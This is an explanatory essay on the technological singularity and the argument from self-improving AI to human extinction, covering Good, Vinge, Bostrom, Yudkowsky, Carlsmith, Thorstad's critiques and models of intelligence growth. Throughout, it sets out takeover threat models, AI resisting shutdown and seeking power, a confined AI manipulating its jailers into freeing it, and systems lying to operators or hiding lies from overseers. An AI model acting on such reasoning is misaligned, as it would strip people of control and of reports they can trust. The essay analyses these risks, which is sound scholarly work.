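# The technological singularity as an argument for existential risk from AI, and its critics

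## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence drives technical progress so fast that history departs from its past course. Some writers picture an event lasting hours, others a phase lasting decades. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the overview to a collection of essays on the subject, reports that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters expect the singularity before the middle of the 21st century.

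The idea matters to AI safety because some people argue that an AI able to improve itself would set off runaway growth in machine intelligence, and that humanity could lose control of its future or die out as a result. Critics reply that nobody has good evidence for such growth, that the argument shifts between different meanings of "intelligence", and that it is closer to prophecy than to prediction. Other worries about AI do not depend on this argument. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, for example, doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that runaway growth will happen, but still expects AI to change work and warfare a great deal.

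### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam published a year after the death of his friend, a mathematician who helped design the early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. He wrote that the trend gave the impression of nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the subject only this one sentence, which concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. He did not use quotation marks, so the phrase may be his own or von Neumann's. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not approach any value, not even infinity. It is unclear how closely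 Ulam meant the comparison.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, brought thinking machines into the idea of a singularity. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he guessed that it would run on large artificial neural networks. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to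 tell people how to keep it under control.

The documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often drop the condition. Walsh, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Barrat also recounts Good's answer to an economic objection. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He later changed his mind about the outcome. In a biographical note of 1998, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

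Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity", which Good never used, to the creation of minds greater than human ones. He first did so in print in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, but the text that people cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it, he predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

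Vinge expected a break by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would be as different from us as we are from animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept leading to a future they could not describe.

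Vinge doubted that such a machine could be controlled. He compared a confined machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and who would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also thought that laws against building one would only ensure that somebody else built it first, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage. He allowed that the singularity might never happen. If the brain had far more computing power than most of his colleagues believed, hardware would level off and no machine would ever "wake up".

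The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much wider audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. His account includes self-improving machines, but he bases it on the exponential growth of information technology, which he traces far into the past and extends into the future. He also expects people to merge with their machines, so the resulting civilization would still be human. He describes the period as neither utopian nor dystopian.

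Good had mentioned control only briefly, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the danger his main subject in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the idea's most thorough critics, treats that book and an article by the philosopher David Chalmers as its two leading philosophical defences. On Thorstad's reading, Bostrom thinks it highly likely that machine intelligence would rise sharply over a period of minutes to years, and that the resulting machines could make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant if things went badly.

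### Three claims under one name

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. One of them, the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. He found that most of the discussion falls into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, had already made the same division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). His version is more useful because he gives each claim a modest form and a strong one.

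Kurzweil argues that technological change is accelerating (*accelerating change*). The modest version of this claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version is that the change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will be invented.

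Vinge's claim is called the *event horizon*, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. In its modest form, the claim is that a world with minds greater than ours will differ from the present in kind, not just in its technology. The strong form is that nobody of merely human intelligence could foresee anything superhuman minds would do. It rests on a comparison with chess, in which you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move next.

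Good's claim is called the *intelligence explosion*. In its modest form, the claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each atom that splits in a nuclear chain reaction causes more than one other to split. In this form, the process continues until it produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

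Yudkowsky observed that the three modest claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict how powerful computers will be in 2099. Suppose she also expects AI to overtake people well before then. Her position is coherent, but it accepts the strong form of accelerating change and has to reject the other two strong claims. She has to reject the event horizon because she is making predictions about a world that minds greater than hers will have shaped, and the intelligence explosion because machines that thought at the speed of transistors would push progress ahead of Moore's law long before 2099.

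The argument for existential risk uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Steady acceleration does not by itself take control away from anyone, and Kurzweil expects people to become part of what is accelerating. If the singularity is an event horizon beyond which nothing can be foreseen, extinction cannot be foreseen either. An intelligence explosion is a specific process that would produce machines far more capable than people, and it may be over before anyone can correct a mistake. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that it wanted to make the consequences of the intelligence explosion good, and did not claim to know how things would go. Philosophers mostly use the narrower meaning. Chalmers remarks in *The Singularity* that people now often call the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity".

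In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden distinguishes a singularity of superintelligent machines from one of superintelligent people, who would use technology to enhance themselves and overcome disease and ageing. Only the machine version bears on the risk argument. Writers usually present it as a threat and the human version as a triumph, and Eden complains that the press regularly confuses the two.

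### A common form and a misleading name

The different versions of the singularity hypothesis share three parts, which Thorstad takes from Eden and colleagues: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and the conclusion that this accelerating growth will bring about a break in human history. For Good, the quantity was intelligence. For Kurzweil, it is, among other things, how much computing a dollar buys. In the version Thorstad argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, the growth is exponential or faster and continues through many orders of magnitude, and the break comes when those agents control human destiny.

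Critics deny different parts of this hypothesis. Some doubt that general intelligence is a quantity. Thorstad grants that it is, for the sake of argument, but disputes the claims about its growth. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no special break, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence need not matter more than the earlier appearance of other complex systems.

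The name suggests a mathematical singularity, which many versions of the idea do not contain. In the simplest kind, the value of a formula goes to infinity at some point. Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − t), where t is time. Its value is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, but it has no value at t = 1, which would require dividing by zero. This is *hyperbolic* growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the value goes to infinity at a finite date. *Exponential* growth, such as 2 raised to the power t, keeps the same percentage rate forever. Its values become enormous (31 digits at t = 100) but are finite at every date, so it has no singularity.

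Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Kurzweil writes that from a mathematical point of view there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only a rate of change so extreme that it would look like one to people living through it. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible, and he regretted that the name had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. That dismissal is too quick, but an exponential curve has no special point to mark a singularity. Kurzweil describes a "knee" where the curve turns sharply upward, but its position depends on the scale of the graph. Anyone who posits exponential growth therefore needs another reason to expect a break in history at a particular time. Exponential growth can also be too slow for an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take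 twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

Partly for that reason, most models of an intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's, are hyperbolic, so they contain a mathematical singularity, a point at which the modeled quantity becomes infinite. Few people take the infinity literally. Sandberg thinks such a model may describe growth well for a time and then stop applying as other factors come into play, so the infinite point is a sign of some abrupt change ahead.

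### The terms of the risk argument

A *narrow AI* can do only one kind of task. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. A *general AI*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, including unfamiliar ones. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do too many things to count as narrow, but people disagree about whether they are general.

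*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Speed alone might not be enough. Vinge called a mind that is only a faster human mind "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Chalmers, quoted by Thorstad, requires a machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

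*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements. Good imagined one machine designing the next. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the process into three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, and chip production. The software loop will probably be the first to run without people, and it has the shortest delays because each cycle requires only training a new model. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building new factories. An explosion might need all three loops or only the software loop.

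*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice a problem and respond to it.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and asked his readers to consider the different ways people treat animals.

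## How the argument runs from self-improving AI to human extinction

An intelligence explosion would not by itself harm anyone. Whether it would lead to extinction depends on who would control the resulting AI and what that AI would do. Thorstad attributes the best-known argument that it would to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The steps are:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of improving AI.
2. The improvements feed on one another, and AI soon becomes superintelligent.
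3. The first system or project to reach superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody else can stop it.
4. A superintelligent system could have almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
5. Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power and resist shutdown (the *instrumental convergence thesis*).
6. Therefore, unless people prevent it, superintelligent AI will probably take control of the future from humanity, and humanity may die out.

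Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem*, an online essay from MIRI the same year, states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

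### From self-improvement to a single winner

The first step relies on Good's point that designing machines is itself intellectual work. MIRI adds that engineers can redesign a digital system far more quickly than anyone could redesign a brain, and that AI already speeds up software development, including AI research.

Whether the improvement then runs away depends on how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). MIRI argues that the human level is not a natural stopping place. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain, because larger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder, whereas engineers can often just connect more processors. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program that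 plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human. These are good reasons to think AI can pass the human level, but weaker reasons to expect a runaway, which requires each gain to make the next one come faster.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that steady progress can have sudden effects. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the most obvious difference is that ours are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet only humans have gone to the moon. They think AI might cross a similar threshold, though they admit that nobody knows where it is. The comparison suggests that a small change in a brain can greatly increase what its owner can do, but it leaves open whether AI's gains would continue past the threshold.

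The third step depends heavily on speed. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one four weeks behind the other. If their systems double in capability every two years, the leader's system is about 3% more capable, but if they double every week, it is 16 times as capable. Bostrom therefore argues that if takeoff lasts months or less, a single project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The superintelligence could then form what he calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

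MIRI illustrates the value of such a lead by asking readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects them to beat the rest of the world as easily as a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. It concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but points out that designers of space probes, who cannot afford many real tests, rely on careful planning and cheap simulations. These methods would shorten the delays by an unknown amount, so nobody can say how much working technology two hundred years of thinking would produce.

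### From superintelligence to conflict with people

A superintelligence with a decisive lead might still be harmless if intelligence brought good values with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that it need not. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, though some critics object that the rest of the argument uses the word differently. A system could be superhumanly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them might want to act on them, but he thinks a system could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding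 requires.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim but then rely on a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives. Bostrom's thesis does not support the stronger claim, so the argument needs some other reason to expect bad goals.

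MIRI's reason is that developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and a system may behave well in training without having the goal they wanted. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but instead of a wish to do that, it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was useful until people invented junk food.

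Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training will produce some wrong goals but doubts that they will be wrong enough for the argument to succeed. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but hurt nobody. In one experiment, an agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this agent was very simple and that language models understand what people want far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because its aim would be to end suffering. MIRI's answer to such evidence is that a system can pass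 an ethics test without having human values. GPT-4o's reply shows that the model could tell what people would object to, which is only weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power.

The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to explain why a wrong goal would be dangerous even if it sounded harmless. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system whose goal is to calculate pi will get further if it keeps running, nobody changes its goal, and it acquires more computers. Improving its own intelligence and technology would also help. Even a goal that sounds limited may not limit the resources a system uses. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

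MIRI compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that captures its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. People would be in a superintelligence's way because they use resources it could use and might build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect. MIRI suggests that the waste heat from rapidly multiplying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

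Thorstad objects that the thesis, as people usually defend it, is too weak to support this conclusion. Power would help with most goals, but it does not follow that most agents will seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with more than one goal might hold back for similar reasons.

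In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and considered every way of arranging a given set of rewards among the states. They proved that if one move opens up all the options that another does and more, the first move is better under at least as many arrangements as the second. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so it offers the fewest options, and avoiding it is better under most arrangements.

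Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles of the agent's values favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, but then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that training does not shuffle an agent's values at random. Most shuffles of his own values would have him harm an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but his preference for helping her is not just luck.

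The argument therefore depends on how well training works. If training gives AI systems real concern for people, the usefulness of power is only one of several considerations for them. Without that concern, a system that could take power at little risk to itself may have no reason to refrain.

### What the explosion contributes

The dispute about goals does not depend on how fast AI improves, but an intelligence explosion would remove most of the ways people might otherwise cope with a system that had bad goals.

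A rapid jump to superintelligence would take people by surprise. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the term "warning shots" for early cases in which a weak system misbehaves, such as by lying to its operators or breaking out of a test environment, and people can still correct it. If only weeks separated the first warning shot from superintelligence, researchers would hardly have time to understand it, and lawmakers would be even less likely to pass a law in time.

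It would also produce a single winner, with no rivals to hold it in check. The lack of rivals matters to instrumental convergence because Bostrom's clearest examples of limitless resource-gathering involve a superintelligence without any. He concedes that other powerful agents would complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands. For instance, a latecomer might find that its competitors had already taken all the resources within reach.

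An intelligence explosion would also make the winning AI far more capable than humans. If a machine is as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, the argument doesn't depend on which weapon the machine would use or how it would get one. MIRI thinks nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but it expects people to lose, as they would in a chess game against Stockfish.

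Finally, people could not learn from their mistakes. Engineers normally make a new technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. MIRI argues that with superintelligence they would have to succeed on the "first critical try", since failure could kill everyone. An intelligence explosion makes this harder because the systems just below superintelligence would exist too briefly to study. Part of the difficulty would remain even if progress took decades. A system may behave well only because it cannot take over, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could.

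### The argument without an explosion

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on runaway self-improvement, though they think it is "decently likely". The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI can replace human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if AI does not improve itself in a loop and developers stop adding computing power.

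Carlsmith's is the most detailed argument of this kind. He distinguishes five things that people often run together under the name of takeoff. Progress might be fast. It might be discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends suggest. It might leave one group far ahead of the others. AI might speed up AI research so much that growth explodes, or a particular system might repeatedly improve itself. Any of these can happen without some of the others, and Carlsmith assumes none of them. He argues that by 2070:

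1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
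4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and arrived at about a 5% chance that all of them hold. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

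Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might use an AI system that could turn on them. In it, scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich, but they would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. Even if everyone knew this, somebody would want their help in the next pandemic, and those who refused to use them would lose business to those who did.

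Other arguments do not require any AI system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people could slowly lose their influence over the main systems of society as present trends and incentives continue, without any sudden advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford what they need to survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anyone who expects AI to level off before it can replace most workers therefore has reason to doubt these scenarios as well as the intelligence explosion. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more worried about the power that superintelligence would confer, since it would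 make dangerous technologies easier to create whether or not the AI escaped control.

### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity, but thinks they face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument does not.

One step in the argument is to explain how an AI system would come to dominate the world. If superintelligence emerges slowly, competitors have time to catch up and people have time to react. Carlsmith replies that no single system has to win, just as humans have power over chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world. The systems also don't have to be far more intelligent than people. Given enough computing power, one system could run many copies of itself, and Carlsmith thinks the copies might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do. A very large number of systems, each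 no more intelligent than a capable person, might then do what the original argument expects of one superintelligence.

This reply has limits, most of which Carlsmith points out himself. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still be less capable than the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI. Misbehaving systems with different goals might hinder one another. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. That could happen if developers all relied on the same flawed methods, but the number of copies does not by itself make it likely.

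A slow takeoff gives people a better chance, but Carlsmith also doubts that having more time would be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so the warning shots could stop while the problem remained. Some developers might also see the danger and carry on anyway for profit or an advantage over rivals. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. But he also notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have refrained from human cloning largely for ethical reasons.

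The argument also needs an account of how AI would have the means to cause an existential catastrophe. Where Bostrom gives a superintelligence vast powers, Carlsmith relies on more ordinary ones, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith does not show how these would add up to the permanent defeat of humanity. Even if someone used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everybody, Thorstad says, the result would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", since chip factories cost billions of dollars and many kinds of research need laboratories and workers.

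Existing weapons may be a poor guide to what AI could do if it produces a century of technological progress in a decade. AI might also gain power peacefully by selling people things they want, or people might hand over power gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Describing how a catastrophe could happen does not show that one is likely. Overwhelming ability is the hardest to replace of the things the intelligence explosion contributes to the original argument.

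The last step is to explain why people should act now. If the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless by then, just as methods for making the rule-based programs of earlier decades safe might be useless for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and probably have more money to spend on the problem. But a slow takeoff, such as one lasting ten years, could still begin soon, and MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away.

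Yudkowsky and Soares add that because nobody knows where the thresholds are, people who wait for clear signs of danger may wait too long. They write that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest. This argument for urgency assumes only that there is a real chance of a fast takeoff, so Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth weaken it but do not refute it.

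### What refuting the singularity would refute

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original argument depends on AI improving itself explosively, because nothing else in it gives one system control of the world before anyone can respond. If AI cannot improve itself this way, the argument fails, and forecasts of the probability of extinction that depend on a sudden takeover should be lower, perhaps by a lot. Thorstad argues only that the singularity is improbable on present evidence, which is a reason to lower those forecasts but not to set them to zero.

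If the intelligence explosion were refuted, the orthogonality thesis would still hold, since it concerns which minds are possible, not how quickly anyone could build them. Instrumental convergence would still hold as a claim about what is useful for most goals, but it would be harder to predict how AI systems with powerful rivals would behave. Carlsmith's argument and the gradual scenarios would also remain, and critics have to answer them separately, as Thorstad does in his paper on power-seeking. To dismiss existential risk from AI altogether, a critic would have to show that AI will not surpass people in the abilities that bring power, or that people will keep such AI under control and not misuse it. Even if an explosion were certain, extinction might not follow, because a superintelligence that cared about people could use its lead to help them.

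## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

The argument for existential risk depends on AI improving quickly and continuing until it far surpasses people. Self-improvement does not guarantee this, since a system could improve itself forever and end up only slightly better. It could also become a thousand times more capable within months. The outcome depends on how a system's ability affects how fast it improves, a relationship that several writers have modeled with equations.

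### Four kinds of growth

Let A be a quantity that grows, such as the speed of computers or the number of people. Its growth may depend on how large it already is. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a simple equation that covers many cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly that rate depends on the size of A. If p is 0, A grows by the same amount every year, which is *linear* growth. If p is 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, which gives *exponential* growth. If p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth. This gives *hyperbolic* growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date.

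A fourth kind, *S-shaped* growth, begins like one of the faster kinds and then levels off as it nears a ceiling. In the table below, A starts at 1 in every column and takes about two years to double for the first time. The hyperbolic column uses p = 2, and the S-shaped column uses exponential growth with a ceiling of 1,000.

| After | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
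| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 10 years | 6 | 32 | 31 | – |
| 20 years | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | – |
| 40 years | 21 | about 1 million | 999 | – |

The exponential column takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and the linear one would take almost 2,000. The hyperbolic column takes just under four years. Its first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

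Those intervals come from an argument about computers that Chalmers calls the *speed explosion* and traces to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems as good as human researchers take over the work. After two years their computers are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if this is right, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

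The table's exponential and S-shaped columns are almost the same for the first ten years, so someone with only those years of data could not tell which curve they were on. World population shows how this can mislead. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the paper noted that world population was still finite. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that anyone who predicts a singularity has to show that fast growth will last through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), not just that growth is fast now. But an S-curve can rise a very long way before it flattens, so the eventual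 end of growth does not show that AI will stop near the human level.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers saw that Good's sequence of ever better machines might never reach superintelligence, because the gains might shrink. The argument therefore depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

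If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the gains compound, and the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If instead the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every generation is still better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Walsh objects on these grounds that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still never get past a fixed limit. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

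Chalmers nevertheless finds the thesis plausible. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next increase larger than 10%. He cites the example of Alan Turing, who helped found computer science. Chalmers regards the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person as relatively small, yet it seems to have separated designing a computer from designing "nothing of importance".

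Thorstad objects that the Turing example shows, at most, that a small difference in ability had a large effect at one moment in the history of computing. Sceptics can accept that, since they deny only that such large effects will continue through a long process of self-improvement. Turing is also a favourable example, because he worked when the field was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries.

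Chalmers suggests restricting the thesis to a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, as long as they are enough to produce superintelligence. This makes his claim easier to believe, but with gains of 10% the thesis still has to hold about 49 times in a row, and the story of Turing covers one step at most.

The thesis also does not specify how long each generation takes. If it were two years, 49 generations would take nearly a century, which would give people plenty of time to respond. Chalmers shortens this time by adding the speed explosion. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and runs twice as fast, there will be infinitely many generations within four years. He adds that even if intelligence soon stopped rising, a small increase in intelligence and a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

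### Bostrom's model

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces generations with continuous growth. In his model, the speed at which a system's intelligence rises depends on two things:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

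Let I be the system's intelligence, and let it start at 1, the level at which the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. People contribute a constant amount of optimization power, a, and the system contributes aI, so the total is a(1 + I). If recalcitrance is constant and equal to 1, then

dI/dt = a(1 + I)

and growth is exponential. More intelligence produces more design effort, but each unit of effort achieves the same as before.

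Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/I. A system twice as intelligent is then half as hard to improve by a further unit. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so the equation becomes

dI/dt = aI(1 + I)

Once I is large, this is roughly aI², so it behaves like Ord's equation with p = 2. Bostrom's figures correspond to a = (ln 2)/18 per month, where ln 2 ≈ 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Human effort alone would then double the system's intelligence every 18 months, a rate people often quote for Moore's law.

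To solve the equation, put everything that involves I on one side and use the fact that 1/(I(1 + I)) equals 1/I − 1/(1 + I). Integrating, with I = 1 at the start, gives

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

where t is the time in months. The left side starts at one half and gets closer to 1 as I grows, but can equal 1 only if I is infinite. The right side equals 1 at t = 18. To find when intelligence has doubled, set I = 2, which makes the left side 2/3. The right side reaches 2/3 after about 7.5 months.

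The system is ten times as intelligent as at the start after 15.5 months, and a hundred times as intelligent after 17.7. It becomes a thousand times as intelligent less than a day before the end of the 18 months. The formula gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, the time people alone would have taken to double the system's intelligence once.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and everything else stays the same, intelligence only triples in the first 18 months and takes about thirteen and a half years to grow a thousandfold. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that each improvement makes the next one harder, a thousandfold increase takes more than 2,000 years. In all three cases, the AI contributes more to its own improvement as it becomes more intelligent.

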